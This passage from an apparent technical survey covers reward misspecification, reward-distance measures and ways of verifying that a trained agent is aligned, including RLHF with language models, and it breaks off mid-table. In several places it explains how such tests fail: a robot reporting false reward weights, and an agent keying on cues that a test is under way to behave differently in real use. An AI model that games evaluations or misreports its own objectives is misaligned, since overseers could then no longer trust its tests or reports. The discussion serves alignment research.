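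Regret in this theorem is calculated after subtracting the regularisation penalty from the reward. An agent that stays close to a poor base policy can therefore have low regret and still be far from the human's best policy. Strong regularisation protects against errors in the reward, but it doesn't produce ε-value alignment as Brown and colleagues define it.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues prove a similar contrast based on how much information the proxy contains about the true reward. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy will do worse than people do now unless the proxy contains an astronomical number of bits about the true reward. Yet for any amount of information, however small, some proxy improves on the present if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. This second result requires that some of the policies available to an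 agent with no information about the reward are better than others.

### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Developers often judge a learned reward by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that this can miss errors in the reward. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, then C, then B. The agent goes to A and looks aligned. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

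Their alternative, *EPIC* (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), compares two reward functions directly. It starts by removing any potential shaping, which doesn't affect the choice of policy, by transforming each function into

$$R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\,\bar{m}$$

Here $m(s)$ is the average reward for taking a random action in state $s$ and landing in a random state, and $\bar{m}$ is the average of $m$ over random states. Shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s')$ to the first term and subtracts the same amount from $\gamma\, m(s')$, so the two cancel. The other terms remove the rest of the shaping similarly. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two transformed functions over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. It ranges from 0 for perfectly correlated functions to 1 for opposite ones, and rescaling either function doesn't change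 it.

Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent optimal for $R'$ has a regret, averaged over starting states, of at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R, R')$$

where $\lVert R \rVert_2$ is the typical size of the true reward. $K$ again measures coverage: at no time may the best policy for either function make a transition more than $K$ times as likely as it is in the chosen set. The bound also applies to environments that nobody has tried, as long as this condition holds there. But it is very loose. With $K = 10$, rewards of typical size 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, guaranteeing a regret of at most 1 requires a distance below 0.0000625.

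Gleave and colleagues designed a reward function called Mirage to show what happens when coverage is poor. In their test, an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward except near one distant spot, across the wall from where the agent starts, where the reward is higher than at the goal. The next table compares Mirage with a reward function learned from preferences between trajectories. Distances are multiplied by 1,000, and the last column gives the true return of agents trained on each function.

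| Reward function | Distance, random behaviour | Distance, expert behaviour | Distance, mixture | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 |
| Learned from preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 |

On random or expert behaviour alone, Mirage looks closer to the true reward than the learned function does, yet agents trained on it do far worse. Random movement rarely reaches the spot where Mirage is wrong, and an expert has no reason to go there. A mixture of the two exposes the error because it includes runs that get round the wall and then wander. Gleave and colleagues conclude that any method that tests a reward model without examining its internals can predict the model's behaviour only on the transitions it tries.

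EPIC gets broad coverage by pairing states at random, so it may compare rewards on transitions that are physically impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward is inaccurate on transitions unlike its training data, and proposes a distance, DARD, that accounts for how the environment works.

Skalse and colleagues went further with *STARC* (standardised reward comparison), a family of distances that also ignores reward moved among the possible outcomes of an action. One member of the family picks any fixed policy $\pi$ and replaces each reward with

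$$\mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^{\pi}(S') - V^{\pi}(s)\right]$$

This is how much better it is to take action $a$ once and then follow $\pi$ than to follow $\pi$ from the start. The method then scales both functions to the same size and measures the distance between them. The distance is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies in the same order. In the garden with the three-step detour, the reward function of the robot that undervalues flowers is at distance zero from the human's. With a five-step detour, the distance is at its maximum because the robot ranks the two routes in the opposite order from the human.

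Suppose an agent changes from policy $\pi_1$ to a policy $\pi_2$ that $R'$ rates at least as highly. Write $J(\pi)$ for the value of a policy under the human's reward, averaged over starting states. Skalse and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) \le U\,\bigl(J_{\max} - J_{\min}\bigr)\,d(R,R')$$

where $d$ is the STARC distance and $U$ is a constant for the environment. They also prove a lower bound of the same form with a smaller constant. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for every such change to be nearly harmless. EPIC has neither property. Its bound depends on the size of the rewards, which can be huge even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same. A regret that looks small beside the rewards may then be everything the agent could have lost. EPIC can also assign a positive distance to two functions that rank all policies identically.

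In 49,152 comparisons on small random problems, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the version of STARC most like them. Estimates were much less accurate in a simulated robot-arm task with continuous movement. The estimated distance from the true reward was about 0.9 for a shaped copy, whose real distance is 0, and 1.7 for the negative of the true reward. These estimates ranked the two rewards correctly but were too inaccurate to use in the regret bound.

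STARC also doesn't fully determine whether an agent is ε-value aligned, because $J$ averages over starting states and can hide a large regret in a rare one. All these distances also require a true reward function for comparison, which Gleave and colleagues acknowledge is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing reward models trained by different methods, since a result that several methods produce is more likely to be correct.

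### Mistaking means for ends

The errors in a learned reward may be systematic. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If the assistant can't tell which, it may serve her more vegetables when she would have preferred a healthier ice cream.

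Their main example has three states. An agent in the *common state* can stay or try to move to the *instrumental goal*, succeeding with probability $p$. There it can stay or move on to the *terminal goal*, from which it returns to the common state. The true rewards in these states are 0, −1 and $M$, respectively, and the human wants the highest undiscounted average reward per step.

Let $p = 0.5$ and $M = 10$. An agent that always moves spends half its time in the common state and a quarter in each of the other two, so its average reward is $(-1 + 10)/4 = 2.25$. This is the best possible average, and the worst is $-1$, which an agent gets by staying at the instrumental goal forever.

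Now suppose the agent learns the *value* of each state and treats it as the reward. Reaching the instrumental goal from the common state takes two steps on average, and each step is worth 2.25 under the best policy, so the instrumental goal is worth 4.5 more than the common state. The terminal goal is worth 7.75 more than the common state, which is the reward of 10 minus 2.25 for the step back.

| State | True reward | Learned reward | Share of time if always moving |
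|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 4.5 | 1/4 |
| Terminal goal | 10 | 7.75 | 1/4 |

Always moving earns an average of about 3.06 per step under the learned reward, and staying at the instrumental goal earns 4.5, so the agent stays there and the human gets −1 per step. This happens even though the learned function ranks the three states sensibly by how promising they are. Potential shaping would avoid the problem because it adds reward when the agent enters a promising state and subtracts it when the agent leaves, whereas the learned function gives the reward again at every step.

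This result depends on Marklund and colleagues' assumption that people comparing two short pieces of behaviour consider both the reward earned so far and the reward they expect to follow from the final state. A standard learning method assumes that people consider only the reward earned so far. If every comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, the method learns the value function plus a constant. More data of the same kind can't correct this. With longer pieces of behaviour, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

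A mixture may be enough to cause the same failure. With $p = 0.5$ and $M = 10$, the agent gets stuck if value makes up more than about 69 per cent of the mixture. With $p = 0.01$ and $M = 1000$, about 1.1 per cent is enough. At that point the learned reward is wrong by at most about 11 in any state, on a scale from −1 to 1,000, but the agent again chooses the worst possible behaviour. This is consistent with the bound of Brown and colleagues, because the error it allows shrinks to zero as the discount factor approaches 1, and this example has no discounting.

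Marklund and colleagues expect trouble when high-reward states are hard to revisit and unrewarding but promising states are easy to revisit. They cite an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent trained on a learned reward stayed on the top rung of a ladder instead of going on to fetch a key. Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem only for the three-state example, and they think real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. Feedback would be safer in principle if people judged how good each action is compared with the best one available, because a reward function that captures these judgements exactly has the same optimal policies as the true one. However, Marklund and colleagues report that agents did poorly in experiments where the learned function was only approximate.

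### Leaving something out

A designer may also get everything in the proxy right but omit something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes. The human wants more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The robot receives a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one.

One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a utility of 16. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. If the system raises these two together, utility climbs to 20 when all four attributes equal 5. Raising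 revenue and engagement further still increases the proxy, so the system continues until they are about 7.07 each and the other two are 0. Utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles in some state, every attribute omitted from its reward function is at its minimum there. Otherwise the robot could reduce an omitted attribute a little further to gain some of an included one. How much harm this does depends on how low the minimum is and on whether gains in other attributes can make up for it.

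Their main theorem gives the exact condition under which harm has no limit. For every level of utility $u$, the feasible states with utility of at least $u$ must form a closed and bounded set, so no attribute can rise or fall forever while utility stays above $u$. Any proxy that omits an attribute then eventually drives utility down to $u$ or below, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds from every starting state, even for a proxy that includes 99 of 100 attributes. The condition fails if the human would always accept one attribute in exchange for another at the rate the constraints allow. For example, if utility is revenue plus well-being and the only limit is that they sum to at most 100, the robot can trade one for the other without end while utility stays at 100.

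The theorem also assumes that the proxy never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a human who keeps updating the proxy as conditions change can, in theory, gain from the robot's work. In the example, the designers could add diversity and well-being to the proxy once utility stopped rising.

Cross and colleagues report a criticism by Neth (2026), who found the result insightful but thought it covered too few kinds of proxy. A proxy might respond to every attribute and still be simpler than the human's real values. Cross and colleagues studied proxies of this kind and found a condition under which some of them are catastrophic. A proxy that includes every attribute can therefore still be dangerous if it gets the relation between them wrong.

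## How can a finished agent be tested for alignment?

Errors in a learned reward are hard to see from outside, so the buyer of a trained robot needs some way to check it. Brown and colleagues call this problem *value alignment verification*. A tester who knows the human's reward function, or can at least consult the human's preferences, gives the robot a set of questions $T$. The tester wants the smallest set that keeps two kinds of mistake rare. For every policy $\pi'$ the robot might have, the test must satisfy

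$$\Pr[\pi' \text{ passes } T] \le \delta_{\text{pass}} \quad \text{if its regret exceeds } \epsilon \text{ from some state}$$

$$\Pr[\pi' \text{ fails } T] \le \delta_{\text{fail}} \quad \text{if its regret is at most } \epsilon \text{ from every state}$$

A useful test must limit both false passes and false failures. If it limited only one, it could meet that limit without asking any questions, by passing every robot or failing every robot. The minimum length of a useful test depends on what the tester may ask and what they can safely assume about the robot.

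### Turning alignment into inequalities

The shortest tests are for a rational robot whose reward is a weighted sum of the same features as the human's. Let $\Phi(s,a)$ list the discounted total of each feature that an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the human's optimal policy. To a robot with weights $w'$, this course of action is worth $w' \cdot \Phi(s,a)$. If $a$ is the human's best action in $s$ and $b$ is any worse one, the test requires

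$$w' \cdot \bigl(\Phi(s,a) - \Phi(s,b)\bigr) > 0$$

Suppose the human has one best action in each state and the robot's weights satisfy this inequality for every state and every worse action. Departing from the human's policy for even one step then lowers the robot's expected return. In an MDP, a policy that no single-step departure can improve is optimal, and the human's policy is the only optimal one here because every departure from it brings a strict loss. A rational robot must therefore follow that policy, so the robot is exactly aligned.

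Each inequality divides the space of possible weights along a flat surface. The region that satisfies all of them is the *aligned reward polytope*.

At the gate with the three-step detour, the delivery robot uses three path steps and no flower cells if it goes round, or (3, 0), and one of each if it cuts through, or (1, 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives (2, −1), so the robot's path weight $w_p$ and flower weight $w_f$ must satisfy $2w_p - w_f > 0$.

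| Robot's weights (path, flowers) | $2w_p - w_f$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −3 | 1 | Passes and goes round |
| −1, −2 | 0 | Fails, because it might take either route |
| −1, −1 | −1 | Fails and cuts through |

The polytope shrinks as the environment grows. Suppose the same robot also works at two more gates, where the detours take five and seven steps. The human would go round at the five-step gate, which requires $4w_p - w_f > 0$, and cut through at the seven-step gate, which requires $w_f - 6w_p > 0$. With a path weight of −1, the flower weight must now be between −6 and −4. Any weights that satisfy these two inequalities also satisfy the one from the three-step gate, so the tester can drop it. Brown and colleagues use linear programming to find and remove redundant inequalities.

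The derivation needs more care if the human is indifferent between options in some state. Suppose two sheds stand beyond a side gate that she never uses, and both are worth the same to her. If the feature counts are based on a visit to the left shed, the inequalities don't exclude a robot that values the right shed so highly that it uses the side gate to reach it. Repeating the inequalities for each of the human's optimal policies would exclude this robot.

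### The cost of different questions

If the tester can read the robot's weights, one question is enough. Brown and colleagues show that other kinds of question can give the same result, but the tester has to ask more of them. In the table, $k$ is the number of features and $d_{\max}$ is the largest number of states that a single action can lead to.

| The tester asks for | Questions needed | Use of the answers |
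|---|---|---|
| The reward weights | 1 | Put them into the inequalities |
| The rewards of particular states | At most $k$ | Solve for the weights |
| The values of states and actions | At most $k(d_{\max}+1)$ | Work out rewards, then weights |
| Preferences between trajectories | One per inequality that isn't redundant | Check each inequality directly |

The delivery robot has two features, so the tester can work out both of its weights from two answers, such as a reward of −1 for a path step and −3 for a flower cell. With ten features, the tester needs ten states whose feature lists are independent of one another.

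Values take more questions because each one combines the reward of the present state with everything that follows. To isolate the reward, the tester subtracts the discounted value of what comes next:

$$R'(s) = Q'(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V'(s')$$

Here $Q'(s,a)$ is the robot's value for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $V'(s')$ is its value for a possible next state. Finding one reward therefore takes up to $d_{\max}+1$ answers. With ten features and actions that lead to at most four states, the tester may need 50 answers.

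A tester can check an inequality on the weights, without seeing the weights themselves, by asking the robot which of two trajectories it prefers. If the trajectories differ in their feature totals by (2, −1), the robot prefers the one with more path steps exactly when $2w_p - w_f$ is positive. The tester has to find trajectories with the right difference, which is harder when actions have random outcomes and $\Phi$ is an average over many possible runs.

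All four methods assume that the robot's answers come from the reward it acts on, but even a rational robot's reports can be inaccurate. A robot that reports weights of −1 and −5 but plans its routes with −1 and −1 would pass the test and then drive through the flowers.

### Testing by watching actions

Actions are harder to misreport, and a tester can observe them even when a robot's internal workings are inaccessible. But a tester who assumes nothing about a policy, treating it as a *black box*, cannot certify that it is exactly aligned from any finite number of observed actions.

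To see why, take any test of $n$ action questions that exactly aligned policies always pass. Start with one of these policies and change it so that in a single state it takes a bad action with probability $\eta$. The new policy is no longer exactly aligned, yet each answer still matches the original policy's with probability at least $1-\eta$, so it passes with probability at least

$$(1-\eta)^n$$

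For any $n$, a small enough $\eta$ brings the robot's chance of passing as close to 1 as desired, so the test cannot guarantee a false-pass rate under any limit below 100 per cent. For example, a robot that errs one time in a million passes a test of 1,000 questions at least 99.9 per cent of the time. The argument relies on chance, so it does not cover a deterministic policy with finitely many states. Asking about every state would show whether such a policy is aligned, but the test would no longer be short.

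Approximate alignment is more promising because very rare errors may cause very little regret, but ruling out errors that are merely uncommon still takes many questions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same formula to safety tests that use harmful prompts. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts has a 73.1 per cent chance of passing a 313-prompt test without a failure. Reducing this chance below 5 per cent takes more than 2,995 prompts, and the largest test the paper reviews has 2,100. Passing that test without a failure would still support the claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate of harm is at most 0.14 per cent. This claim covers only the kinds of prompt in the test, whereas ε-value alignment covers every state.

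Brown and colleagues accept some risk of false passes and propose three heuristics for choosing which states to ask about.

- *Critical states* are those where the human's best action is worth much more than the average action. Sandy Huang and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 to help people judge when to trust a robot.
- The *machine teaching* heuristic looks for a small set of demonstrations that would teach the human's reward to an IRL learner as fully as demonstrations can. The tester then asks what the robot would do in the states along those demonstrations.
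- The *polytope* heuristic removes the redundant inequalities and asks about the state behind each one that remains.

The three gates show how the choice can matter. The robot's weights here are −1 and −3.

| Steps to go round | Best action's lead over the average | Inequality needed? | Human / robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | No | Round / round |
| 5 | 0.5 | Yes | Round / through |
| 7 | 0.5 | Yes | Through / through |

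If a state counts as critical when the lead is at least 1, the tester asks only about the three-step gate, and the robot passes. With the polytope heuristic, the tester asks about the other two gates and finds the error at the five-step gate. A tester using machine teaching would also ask about those two, since they convey everything the human's choices reveal about her weights. Lowering the threshold for critical states would also catch the error but would require an extra question.

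An exactly aligned robot passes all of these tests because every action it takes is optimal for the human, so the tests can err only by passing a misaligned robot. Even the polytope heuristic can make this error in longer tasks, where a robot's next action depends on what it plans to do later. The robot may take the right action in each tested state as part of a plan that includes wrong actions in other states.

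### Two environments for every environment

A robot that passes a test in one garden may fail in another. Brown and colleagues prove that, for a rational robot, two specially built environments can be enough to verify alignment in infinitely many others with the same states. Their proof uses the error bound from the previous section, under which a robot is ε-value aligned if its reward for every state is within $\epsilon(1-\gamma)/2$ of the human's.

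The test measures the robot's rewards by offering it gambles. The tester scales the human's rewards so that her worst state has reward 0 and her best has reward 1. In each state, the robot can either stay permanently or take a gamble that moves it permanently to the best state with probability $\alpha$ and to the worst state otherwise. A rational agent stays if its scaled reward for the present state is above $\alpha$ and gambles if it is below.

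With a discount factor of 0.9 and an ε of 1, the permitted error is 0.05. For a state worth 0.6 to the human, one environment offers a gamble with $\alpha = 0.55$, which the robot should refuse, and the other offers one with $\alpha = 0.65$, which it should accept. If the robot refuses the first and accepts the second, it values the state between 0.55 and 0.65. If it chooses correctly in every state of both environments, all its rewards are accurate enough for the bound to apply.

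The test takes more work than its two questions suggest, because the answer to each is a whole policy. In a workshop with 1,000 states, the tester has to check 2,000 choices. The test also needs a world in which a robot can jump from a store cupboard to the best place in the building with a chosen probability. A simulation makes this possible, but the tester then has to trust that the robot would act on the same reward outside it.

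The proof shows that passing the test is sufficient for alignment, but an aligned robot can still fail. Suppose a robot's scaled rewards are all correct except that it values the state worth 0.6 at 0.54. It accepts the gamble with $\alpha = 0.55$ and fails. But its error is at most 0.06 per time step, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the robot loses at most 0.6 in value in any environment. It is therefore ε-value aligned in every environment.

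Another problem is that the theorem allows the discount factor to vary between environments, although the gambles depend on it. A permitted error of 0.05 limits regret to 1 when the discount factor is 0.9, but only to 10 when it is 0.99. A tester could use the highest discount factor the robot will ever face, but no permitted error above zero works for every discount factor below 1. A robot with the same reward in every state could also pass by luck, because it is indifferent between staying and gambling. The proof doesn't exclude this, because it divides by the difference between the robot's highest and lowest rewards, which is zero here.

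### How the tests performed

Brown and colleagues first tried their methods in gridworlds, which are simulated grids that an agent crosses square by square. Tests based on reward weights or on preferences between trajectories were perfectly accurate. This is expected in theory because, for rational robots with the right features, these tests check the same inequalities that guarantee alignment. The result mainly confirms that the method works as designed after redundant questions are removed.

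Panigrahi and Patnaik (2022) repeated the gridworld experiments in *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, writing their own code for the whole procedure. They also gave the robots more actions and used rewards that were not simple weighted sums of the features. They report that a few questions were enough for high accuracy, with few false passes or false failures. This suggests that the tests can still work when rewards are somewhat nonlinear, at least in small grids.

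A driving simulation was a harder case, because cars move continuously and the tester didn't start from a written reward function. Brown and colleagues built these tests from preferences between pairs of trajectories, with each preference supplying one inequality. The best tests reached 100 per cent accuracy, one of them with only six questions. The experiment counted a reward function as truly aligned if it agreed with the human's preferences on more than 1,000 other questions, so the six questions gave the same results as a much longer questionnaire. The experiment didn't measure the regret of the resulting driving from every state.

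Brown and colleagues also ran a pilot study with their own preferences, the only one of these experiments to use real human preferences instead of simulated ones. Its result was by far the weakest, with accuracy peaking at 72 per cent. Real people answer inconsistently, and the alignment labels were also uncertain because the researchers now judged alignment by whether the driving looked reasonable. The study can't separate the effects of these two changes.

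### Asking the robot to explain its reward

A tester may not know which situations to ask about. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) describes a self-driving car that learned from data in which drivers always stopped for people walking dogs, but no dogs appeared on their own. A reward for stopping only when a person and a dog appear together fits this data as well as the intended reward, which is for stopping for either. A car that learned the wrong reward might not stop for a stray dog.

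Their method, REVEALE, can expose this error without showing the car a stray dog. The tester picks a familiar scene, such as a person walking two dogs, and asks how much each feature contributed to the reward. *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024), by the same three researchers, gives a sample answer: 0.25 for the pedestrian, 0.15 for the dogs, 0.5 for the two together and 0.1 for other objects. The low value for dogs suggests that the car would undervalue stopping for a dog alone. If the tester rejects the explanation, the method produces another from a different reward function that fits the data. The tester chooses the better explanation, and the car updates its belief about the reward.

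For a linear reward, the most informative explanation is the *gradient*, which is how much the reward changes with each feature. The gradient is the list of weights, so a single correct gradient from the tester is enough to determine the whole reward function. A choice between two explanations gives less information. Mahmud and colleagues calculate that each choice halves the set of remaining reward functions on average, so seven choices should eliminate more than 99 per cent of them. They assume that the explanations point in random directions, and acknowledge that this may not hold in practice. In their experiments with linear rewards, they used 64 choices.

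The method was tested in five small simulated worlds where the training data had misleading patterns. The table gives the average true reward that agents earned in new situations. *Saliency maps* are explanations that show how strongly a feature matters but not whether it is good or bad.

| World | No explanations | Gradients, ranked | Saliency maps, ranked | True reward known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
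| Water to avoid | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Dogs and pedestrians | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| Lava to avoid | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Choice of road | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| Coins and enemies | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

Gradients brought the agents close to the best possible result in four of the five worlds. More of the original kind of data could not replace them, since accuracy on linear rewards stopped improving after 128 trajectories. In the dog world, the agent did much worse with saliency maps than with no explanations. The maps showed that dogs mattered, but not whether the reward for them should be positive or negative.

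The averages also hide some failures. With ranked gradients, the agent in the dog world earned almost the best possible reward but still ran into risky states about 11 per cent of the time. The theoretical results assume that all the tester's judgements are correct. Mahmud and colleagues (2024) leave formal guarantees for less accurate testers to future work.

The REVEALE paper argues that its method improves on value alignment verification because it can repair a wrong reward as well as detect one, which is an advantage. The paper also objects that the earlier tests cannot verify performance in situations that did not occur in training. This seems too strong, because a tester who knows the human's weights can compute the inequalities for a garden the robot has never seen, and the two-environment theorem is about unseen environments. The objection applies when the tester has only the training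 data to build questions from, and REVEALE is most useful in that case.

Trinh and colleagues' self-assessment works even when nobody can supply the true reward. The robot calculates how much regret its policy would have under each reward function it considers possible. It then finds a level that its regret is very likely to stay below, known as the *value at risk*. If it assigns 95 per cent probability to reward functions under which its regret is at most 5 per cent, it can report that limit with 95 per cent confidence. But this confidence depends on how accurate the robot's beliefs about the reward are, and they may leave out something that matters, such as flowers.

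### Rationality and shared features

The short tests depend on two assumptions about the robot, and if either is false, a misaligned robot can pass. For example, a robot with exactly the right weights but a poor route planner passes the weight test and still has regret, because it isn't rational in the required sense. This failure is likely to be common, since robots trained by reinforcement learning are rarely perfectly optimal for any simple reward.

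A weighted sum of features can express complicated preferences because, as Brown and colleagues point out, a feature can be any function of the state, however complicated, including one that a neural network has learned. This defends the assumption of linearity better than the assumption that the human and the robot share the same features. Suppose the delivery robot's flower detector doesn't recognise white flowers. Even if its weights are −1 and −5, like the human's, it will drive through a bed of white roses. An action test could catch this because it doesn't depend on the robot's features, but only if the test includes a gate with white flowers.

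A robot may also use a feature that the tester never thought of, such as a sign that a test is under way. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that a finite behavioural test cannot distinguish two objectives that produce the same behaviour throughout the test but different behaviour outside it. In the paper's example, an agent must cross a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails, but only half the layouts in real use do. An agent that avoids lava only when it sees guardrails gets a perfect score, and testing it on more layouts with guardrails wouldn't expose the flaw.

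The agent needn't intend to deceive anyone, since ordinary overfitting to the guardrails has the same effect. Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour in a test can differ from behaviour in use. Let $I$ measure, in natural units of information, how much the agent's observations reveal about which of the two it is in. If both are equally likely beforehand, the probability of any behaviour can differ between them by at most

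$$\sqrt{2I}$$

If $I$ is 0.005, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. Lowering this limit to 1 point requires an $I$ of 0.00005, so the limit is reassuring only if the test resembles real use very closely.

### Testing against a population of requirements

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) represents what people want as a large population of separate requirements rather than a single true reward function. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to stop fully at stop signs and another to avoid collisions in rare hazards. Each has its own measure of loss between 0 and 1, its own distribution of situations, and a threshold for acceptable average loss, so a car can't make up for hitting obstacles by driving more smoothly on empty roads.

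Their test draws $n$ requirements at random, tries the system in $k$ random situations for each, and passes it only if its measured loss is within the threshold every time. Suppose the system violates more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of all requirements by more than a margin $m$. When the test draws one of these, sampling luck hides the violation with probability at most $e^{-2km^2}$. Each draw therefore exposes the system with probability at least $\epsilon(1 - e^{-2km^2})$, and the chance that it passes all $n$ is at most

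$$\exp\left(-n\,\epsilon\,(1 - e^{-2km^2})\right)$$

A tester needs 21,000 trials, covering 600 requirements in 35 situations each, to be 95 per cent sure of catching a system that violates more than 1 per cent of requirements by more than 0.1.

Like the two-environment test, this one limits false passes but not false failures. A system that exactly meets a requirement can fail it through bad luck in the sample, and with 600 requirements it has many chances to do so. If a good system beats every threshold by 0.1, the same kind of calculation shows that 470 situations per requirement would let it pass at least 95 per cent of the time, but this raises the total to 282,000 trials.

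The guarantee applies only to a system that the developers fixed before the test. If they use the results to improve it, they need fresh requirements to test it again. The guarantee is also weaker than ε-value alignment, because a system that passes may still badly violate nearly 1 per cent of the requirements, possibly including the most important one. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose requirements that faithfully represent what people want, so the problem of specifying the true reward becomes one of specifying the population of requirements.

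### Limits on any general verifier

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) argues that no computer program could check alignment for every possible AI system, by constructing a model that any such program would misjudge. The usual form of this argument supposes that a verifier takes the code of any model and always decides correctly whether the model is aligned. A programmer could then write a model that runs the verifier on its own code, misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned", and behaves well if it is "misaligned". The verifier is wrong in both cases, so no such verifier can exist.

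*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from Rice's theorem of 1953, which applies to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour over all inputs. The 2024 paper considers the objection that the question is decidable in principle for real computers because their memory is finite. But a memory of $M$ bits has $2^M$ possible states, or about $10^{30}$ for just 100 bits, so checking them all is infeasible.

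These results concern arbitrary programs and don't rule out checking a particular, restricted one. A tester needs only a few multiplications to check whether the delivery robot's weights satisfy the inequalities. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) acknowledges that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions, but notes that even simple properties of common neural networks are NP-complete to verify. In the worst case, no known method can check a large network in a reasonable time. A designer who wants a testable robot therefore has reason to give it a reward function people can read and a planner simple enough for them to verify that the robot acts on that function.

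## How does the definition apply to language models?

Theorists usually treat a language model as a policy that makes a single choice. The state is a prompt $x$, the action is a whole response $y$, and the model gives each response a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. The true reward $r^{\star}(x,y)$ scores the response. It might measure how far people like it or, as Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, suggest, whether it passes a proof checker or a set of software tests. The reward arrives all at once, so there is nothing to discount. As Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, define it, regret is the expected true reward that the user loses on a given prompt:

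$$\text{regret}(\pi;x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^{\star}}\left[r^{\star}(x,y)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r^{\star}(x,y)\right]$$

Here $\pi^{\star}$ is the policy with the highest expected true reward. The definition of Brown and colleagues applies directly, so a model is ε-value aligned if this regret is at most ε for every prompt. Developers optimise a learned reward $\hat r$ instead of $r^{\star}$.

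### A penalty for leaving the starting model

For language models, the regularisation penalty described earlier usually measures the distance from the starting model $\pi_0$ by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

It is 0 when the two policies agree. If the starting model chooses evenly between two responses, a policy that always gives the first has a divergence of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

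$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\hat r(x,y)\right] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

As before, the solution gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta \hat r(x,y)}$. Even if the learned reward is perfect, this policy does not have the highest true reward. Without the penalty, the model could give the best response every time, but here the exponential is never zero, so every response that the starting model might give keeps some probability. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response's probability can change by more than a factor of $e^{\beta}$. With $\beta = 2$ the factor is about 7.4, so a terrible response that the starting model gives 10 per cent of the time will still appear at least 1.35 per cent of the time.

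*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the penalty does not correct a wrong reward, and that some recent large-scale training omits the penalty.

### One policy, several regrets

Suppose a model answers a question and gets a true reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The starting model answers correctly half the time, and $\beta$ is 2. With a perfect learned reward, the penalised optimum answers correctly with probability $e^2/(e^2+1) \approx 0.881$, so its true-reward regret is 0.119.

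*KL-regularised regret* is how far the model's policy falls short of this optimum on the whole penalised objective, computed with the true reward instead of the learned one. If the learned reward favours the right answer by only 0.2, the model gives that answer with probability 0.599. The policy then scores 0.589 after the penalty, against 0.717 for the optimum, so the KL-regularised regret is 0.128.

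*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) proposes *temperature-zero regret* for a different purpose. This is the true reward lost by always giving the response that the learned reward ranks highest. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its output, and at zero the model always picks the top option.

| Learned lead of the right answer | Chance of a right answer | True-reward regret | KL-regularised regret | Temperature-zero regret |
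|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0 | 0 |
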